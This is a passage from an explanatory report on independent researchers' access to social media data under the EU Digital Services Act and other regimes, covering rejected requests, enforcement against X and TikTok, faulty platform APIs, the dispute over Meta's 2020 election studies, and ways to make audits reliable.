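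*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports the latest available count, from a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller on 16 September. Regulators had still not approved any request, nearly eleven months after the portal opened. Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues as superficial. So applicants have to guess what internal data exists, which must be particularly hard for something like an information bonus that no company has described.

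### A rejected request

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data. The research team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to obtain, and for internal material such as content that users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

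They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. In February 2026 the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven criteria. It was not satisfied with their evidence of researcher status, independence or data security, their justification for the data and time frames, or their plans for publishing results without endangering personal data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi attribute much of this to their own preparation. For example, the documents they submitted to prove their full-time university employment were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion. They also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their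 university's lawyers and data security staff from the start.

One early rejection suggests that a small university team will struggle to use the right. It doesn't show that the right is worthless, particularly as the applicants accept many of the objections. Comparing exploration on TikTok and YouTube would be even harder, since Weller points out that each platform requires a separate application.

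### Enforcement against X and TikTok

The Commission has been quicker to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA, partly because X had obstructed researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had set restrictive conditions, delayed application reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked independent data collection. The decision also established that platforms can't use prices to restrict research, and that their contracts can't ban scraping (the automated collection of public pages).

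In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher-access duties and gave it six months to carry the plan out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X therefore has until January 2027. Better access to public posts would help researchers measure which posts were available to recommend, but it wouldn't give them access to X's internal experiments.

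The TikTok cases concern the recommender more directly. In February 2026 the Commission raised preliminary concerns about addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. In July it issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors. On 6 November it added the "rabbit hole effect", in which the For You feed repeatedly shows someone videos about sadness, isolation or body image because they interacted with similar ones.

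TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are preliminary, so the Commission has not yet decided whether TikTok broke the law. Peers notes that a company in this position can offer binding commitments to avoid a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* shows that the November findings concern how TikTok assessed and reduced the risks of its feed. The Commission does not accuse TikTok of pursuing a hidden goal. It describes exploitation rather than exploration, which we would expect from a system built only for engagement. If anything, its complaint is that TikTok shows vulnerable people too few unfamiliar videos.

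If TikTok responds by spacing similar videos further apart, feeds will become more varied, and as a side effect TikTok will learn more about its users' other tastes. Researchers who ran test accounts before and after the change could easily mistake this for a new effort to collect data about users. The case could still produce evidence about the recommender's objectives if the final decision quotes TikTok's internal tests, such as tests of how much viewing time it would lose by interrupting harmful sequences.

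### The case for secrecy

Viewing histories can reveal a person's health, politics or sexuality. Removing the name gives limited protection when a history contains tens of thousands of videos, because hardly anyone else will have watched the same ones. Platforms can also point to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app.

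Companies have other reasons to protect their formulas and test results. A competitor could copy weights that took years of experiments to find, and spammers could exploit them. Anyone who knows that X gives a copied link the same weight as 40 likes has an incentive to get links copied, whether or not people like the post. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, accepts that access must respect businesses' legitimate interests as well as users' privacy.

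Weller answered the privacy argument well by pointing out that platforms regularly sell paying customers the data they call too sensitive for researchers. Privacy is also a weak reason to withhold a set of weights or the average result of an A/B test, since both can be released without revealing anything about an individual. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to deny people their own viewing histories.

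The delegated act deals with these conflicts mainly by controlling how researchers access the data. Commercial considerations should not automatically lead to a request being refused, but they can justify stricter conditions. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment where each has an individual login, the operator logs their access, and the data never leaves.

Publication is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Suppose researchers find that a platform gives up 0.3% of engagement to collect information that never raises engagement enough to make up for the loss. They must publish their results, but the figure may be a trade secret, and outside reviewers can't check it without the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such research may need new forms of peer review. To show what the platform optimises, it might be enough to publish that it gives information more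 weight than engagement justifies, without giving the figure, if independent reviewers could check the calculation inside the secure environment.

### Access outside the European Union

In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator, Ofcom, has stronger rights than researchers do. The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to require a company to demonstrate how its algorithms work and to run tests for it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a right of access for researchers. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that the taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers. Boutopoulou (2026), who was lead author on the taskforce's report, asks in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers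 work. The same question would arise if a British regulator ordered a platform to explore less with children's feeds.

In the United States, outsiders have learned most about platforms' goals from leaks and lawsuits. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2021, would give vetted researchers access to platform data. State laws such as New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 restrict feeds that use a minor's data to choose posts, so applying them doesn't require knowing what a feed optimises. Disclosure laws can also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law requiring platforms to report on their content policies probably violated that protection.

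Under Chinese national rules in force since March 2022, providers of recommender systems that can influence public opinion must register them with the internet regulator within ten working days of starting the service. They must file the type of algorithm, what they use it for and a self-assessment. The authorities may therefore know a good deal about what a recommender is for, especially in Beijing, where the 2025 order also covers objectives. The national rules don't give independent researchers a right to check the filings. They do require providers to let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe them.

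## Practical obstacles and the reliability of audits

Most researchers still depend on the data that platforms choose to offer and on what they can collect themselves. Both sources have shrunk since 2021. Platforms have also supplied faulty data several times, so an audit can reach a wrong conclusion even if its method is sound.

### Closed interfaces

Until 2023, Twitter gave academics free access to a research interface, or API, that let their programs request posts directly from the company's servers. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, as Boutopoulou recounts. Elon Musk said scammers were abusing Twitter's free access, and Meta said its new Content Library gave a fuller picture than CrowdTangle. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* reports that a manager who had overseen CrowdTangle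 left Facebook because, in the manager's view, the company didn't want outsiders to have data they could use to hold it accountable.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested the Content Library and TikTok's Research API. They recorded over 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to two test accounts during election campaigns, then looked for them in these tools. About 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts were available there.

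The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude about 2.5% of the posts in the test. TikTok's gap probably consists mostly of posts that were no longer on the platform, since 23% were not publicly online by early March 2025. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others.

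Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer online. This protects people who regret what they posted, but it means a second team can't check the first team's results on the same data. Auditors also lose the posts that moderators took down, which they would need for studying how a recommender treats harmful material.

Some of the missing details bear directly on what a feed optimises. Instagram sends users' browsers some data fields whose names suggest reduced distribution, sharing restrictions or eligibility for advertising revenue, but the research tools omit them. With these fields, an auditor might be able to distinguish a post that the system predicted would do badly from one that Meta had deliberately demoted. However, Bekavac and Mayer had to infer the fields' meanings from their names.

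### Legal action against researchers

Researchers can collect data without a platform's help, but platforms' terms usually forbid automated collection. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and cited its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

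The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch ended a similar project on Instagram feeds that year, saying that Facebook had threatened it. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had used an automated tool to collect posts for reports on hate speech. X accused CCDH of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 on free speech grounds, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*.

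X appealed. It says it objects to unlawful access and scraping, not to the reports, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the appeal judges appeared sceptical at a hearing on 30 September 2026. The judges have not yet ruled.

Researchers' legal risk depends largely on what a company can claim as damages. X says the research cost it millions of dollars, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. If courts treated lost advertising as damages for breaking an anti-scraping clause, researchers could owe the most when their findings were accurate and advertisers took them seriously. The Knight Institute and other civil liberties groups argue that courts shouldn't enforce such clauses when a company uses them to avoid the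 stricter rules for defamation.

CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, could also be deported from the United States. In September 2026 a judge dismissed his suit to stop the Trump administration from detaining and deporting him over his work on online safety, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026).

### Errors in official data

In 2018 Facebook began working with Social Science One, an academic consortium, to share data on how often people viewed, clicked and shared links. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those with no detectable political leaning. At least 110 researchers had already received it, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*. Engadget reported that the error came to light because of a transparency report Facebook had released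 in August.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, calculated how the error had affected their results. The share of clicks that went to fake news was 10% in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. If both halves of the users clicked equally often, the share for the half missing from the faulty data must have been about 4%.

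The corrected figure was still far above the 2.5% that the researchers found for all Facebook clicks in a separate panel run by the measurement company Nielsen. The gap remained because the dataset deliberately included only links with at least 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly. When the researchers applied the same threshold to the Nielsen data, they also got 7%. Omitting half the users had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests the omission was a mistake rather than an attempt to mislead.

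A different fault made TikTok's Research API greatly understate views and shares. Darius (2024), in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, describes collecting posts by about 400 European parties around the 2024 European elections. Some numbers looked odd, so the team compared them with TikTok's website and discovered the error. Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the margin of error*, found view counts that were too low by several orders of magnitude. TikTok had repaired the fault by July 2024.

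TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes low counts to archived data, which can take up to ten days to update. That could explain a large error for a new video, but hardly for one several weeks old.

Such errors could easily mislead a test for favouritism. Suppose TikTok staff promote a video to a million viewers and 20,000 of them like it, a rate of 2%. If the API reports only 200,000 views, the rate appears to be 10%, and the auditor may conclude that the video reached so many people because viewers liked it.

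Videos can also be missing from the API. For *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues looked up about 260,000 videos from donated viewing histories. About one in eight was publicly visible on TikTok but unavailable through the API. The missing videos included almost 10,000 advertisements, so anyone who used the API to measure how much advertising people see would underestimate it. TikTok's documentation explains some of the other gaps, such as the exclusion of Canadian creators, but the team found no explanation for many of them.

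### The dispute over the 2020 election studies

Working directly with a company gives researchers better data but makes them more dependent on that company. The best-known example is the 2020 experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that the change had no significant effect on political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months. As already mentioned, the share of untrustworthy content was 70% larger in Facebook's chronological feed than in its normal ranked feed.

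Meta paid for the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors. The agreement let Meta reject study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and gave the academic lead authors the final say over the text, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Meta cited the studies as further evidence that its platforms alone do little to cause polarisation.

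Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, while the experiment was running. These "break-glass" measures were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argued that the measures could account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues had found.

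In the experiment, the ranked feed had 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one, or about 41% less. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout, ordinary ranking would have had about 78% as much (0.591 / 0.76), or 22% less. But the fall began on 3 November and so affected only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which would leave ordinary ranking with about 32% less. These rough estimates combine two definitions of "untrustworthy" and assume that the measures didn't affect the chronological feed, but they suggest that the criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction.

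The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking might have produced different results. They stood by their overall conclusions. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

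The argument has since widened to the whole partnership. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the charge that it gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables, though they agree that companies have too much power over access. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes results hard to replicate. The critics seem right about the omission, because readers warned only that another ranking might give other results wouldn't know that the ranking changed halfway through.

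The episode also weakens the inference that Facebook's scoring formula gave weight to quality, since some of that weight may have been temporary. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 measures, using a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to a classifier's estimate of how likely it was to break the rules, so a post rated 30% likely to be hate speech lost 30% of its distribution. Facebook withdrew several measures by early December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. It later dropped some changes to groups because an internal study found that they reduced harm but also greatly reduced the groups' growth.

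The academics had registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to adjust the analysis to suit the results. Meta was under no similar constraint and could change the ranking without telling the public. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could make such changes to look better while researchers are studying it, but they don't show that Meta did so.

An experiment's design can reduce this dependence. In the 2024 study that used a browser extension to move hostile posts up or down X users' feeds, every group started from X's own ranking, so any change X made would have reached all of them. In the Facebook experiment, a change to the ranking algorithm mainly affected one side of the comparison.

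### When a safety score becomes a target

Regulators may want a simple score for a feed, such as the share of harmful videos that teenagers see. If a platform knows that a regulator will judge it by that score, its managers have a reason to add the score to their launch metrics. Engineers may then improve the score more than they reduce the harm, even if nobody intends to deceive the regulator.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, set out what a score must guarantee to remain trustworthy under this pressure. It should not improve if people see just as much harmful material as before, and it should give an upper limit for the actual harm, whatever the platform does. Suppose a metric gives every harmful item at least 0.85 points out of 1, and the average across a feed is 0.20. Then at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5% of the feed can be harmful. If labelling errors could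 hide another 3%, the limit rises to 26.5%.

This guarantee holds only if the auditor fixes and publishes the rules in advance, correctly judges which items are equally harmful, and knows the maximum labelling error. An average error rate isn't enough, because the errors could be concentrated in the items the platform shows most. The framework also doesn't account for sampling error or disputes over the rules themselves, and Burnat and Davidson tested it only on artificial data.

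### Making audits more reliable

Four remedies address different weaknesses.

| Remedy | What it can detect | Main cost | Privacy risk | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated audits | Changes in the feed or in the data | Staff time to maintain code and accounts | Low with test accounts | Rarely explain why something changed |
| Several independent sources | Errors in any one source | Separate collection systems and legal advice | Higher if researchers combine personal records | Sources may share a flaw |
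| Checking official data against donated data | Missing videos and wrong counts | Recruiting donors and working within query limits | High, because viewing histories are revealing | Donors may not be typical users |
| Inspection inside the company | Ranking changes, weights and test results | Experts, secure access and legal powers | High for user records, low for weights | Inspectors may not know what to ask for |

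Finding out that official data has gaps can be quick. If an API omits one public video in eight, checking 25 randomly chosen public videos has about a 96% chance of turning up at least one that is missing. Working out which videos are missing, and why, takes much longer. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues had about 32,000 videos left to test individually, twice each. At 1,000 requests a day, that would have taken 64 days.

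Donated histories are not fully independent of the platform, because it produces the files. These files can also be incomplete, as with the test accounts whose likes were missing from TikTok's data exports. A browser extension that records what appears on a volunteer's screen avoids this problem, but it may capture posts by friends who never agreed to take part, and it can break the platform's terms. TikTok and Meta restrict how researchers may combine official data with data from elsewhere, which could prevent some checks that would reveal errors.

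Meßmer and Degeling want auditors to design audits whose results are comparable over time and between platforms. Comparing a few hundred view counts with the website each week could have revealed the TikTok fault within days. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues have set up a small version of this, a public dashboard that checks every day whether ten videos are available through the API. But someone has to pay for such work indefinitely, and Darius doubts that volunteers can sustain it. He proposes an independent body to test the data that platforms supply, along with a credible threat of fines.

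Of the four remedies, only inspection inside the company gives direct access to formulas and launch decisions, but it is the hardest to obtain. In *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, even when the laws are good, so public and political pressure has to support the legal duties.

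A dated list of major ranking changes would be an easier first step, with almost no risk to users' privacy. Facebook gave such a list of its emergency measures to the congressional committee investigating the Capitol attack, but the committee never published it. With that list, Guess and colleagues could have analysed the periods before and after each change separately. A platform might leave changes out of its list, so an inspector would need to check the list against the company's records of when engineers changed the code and settings.
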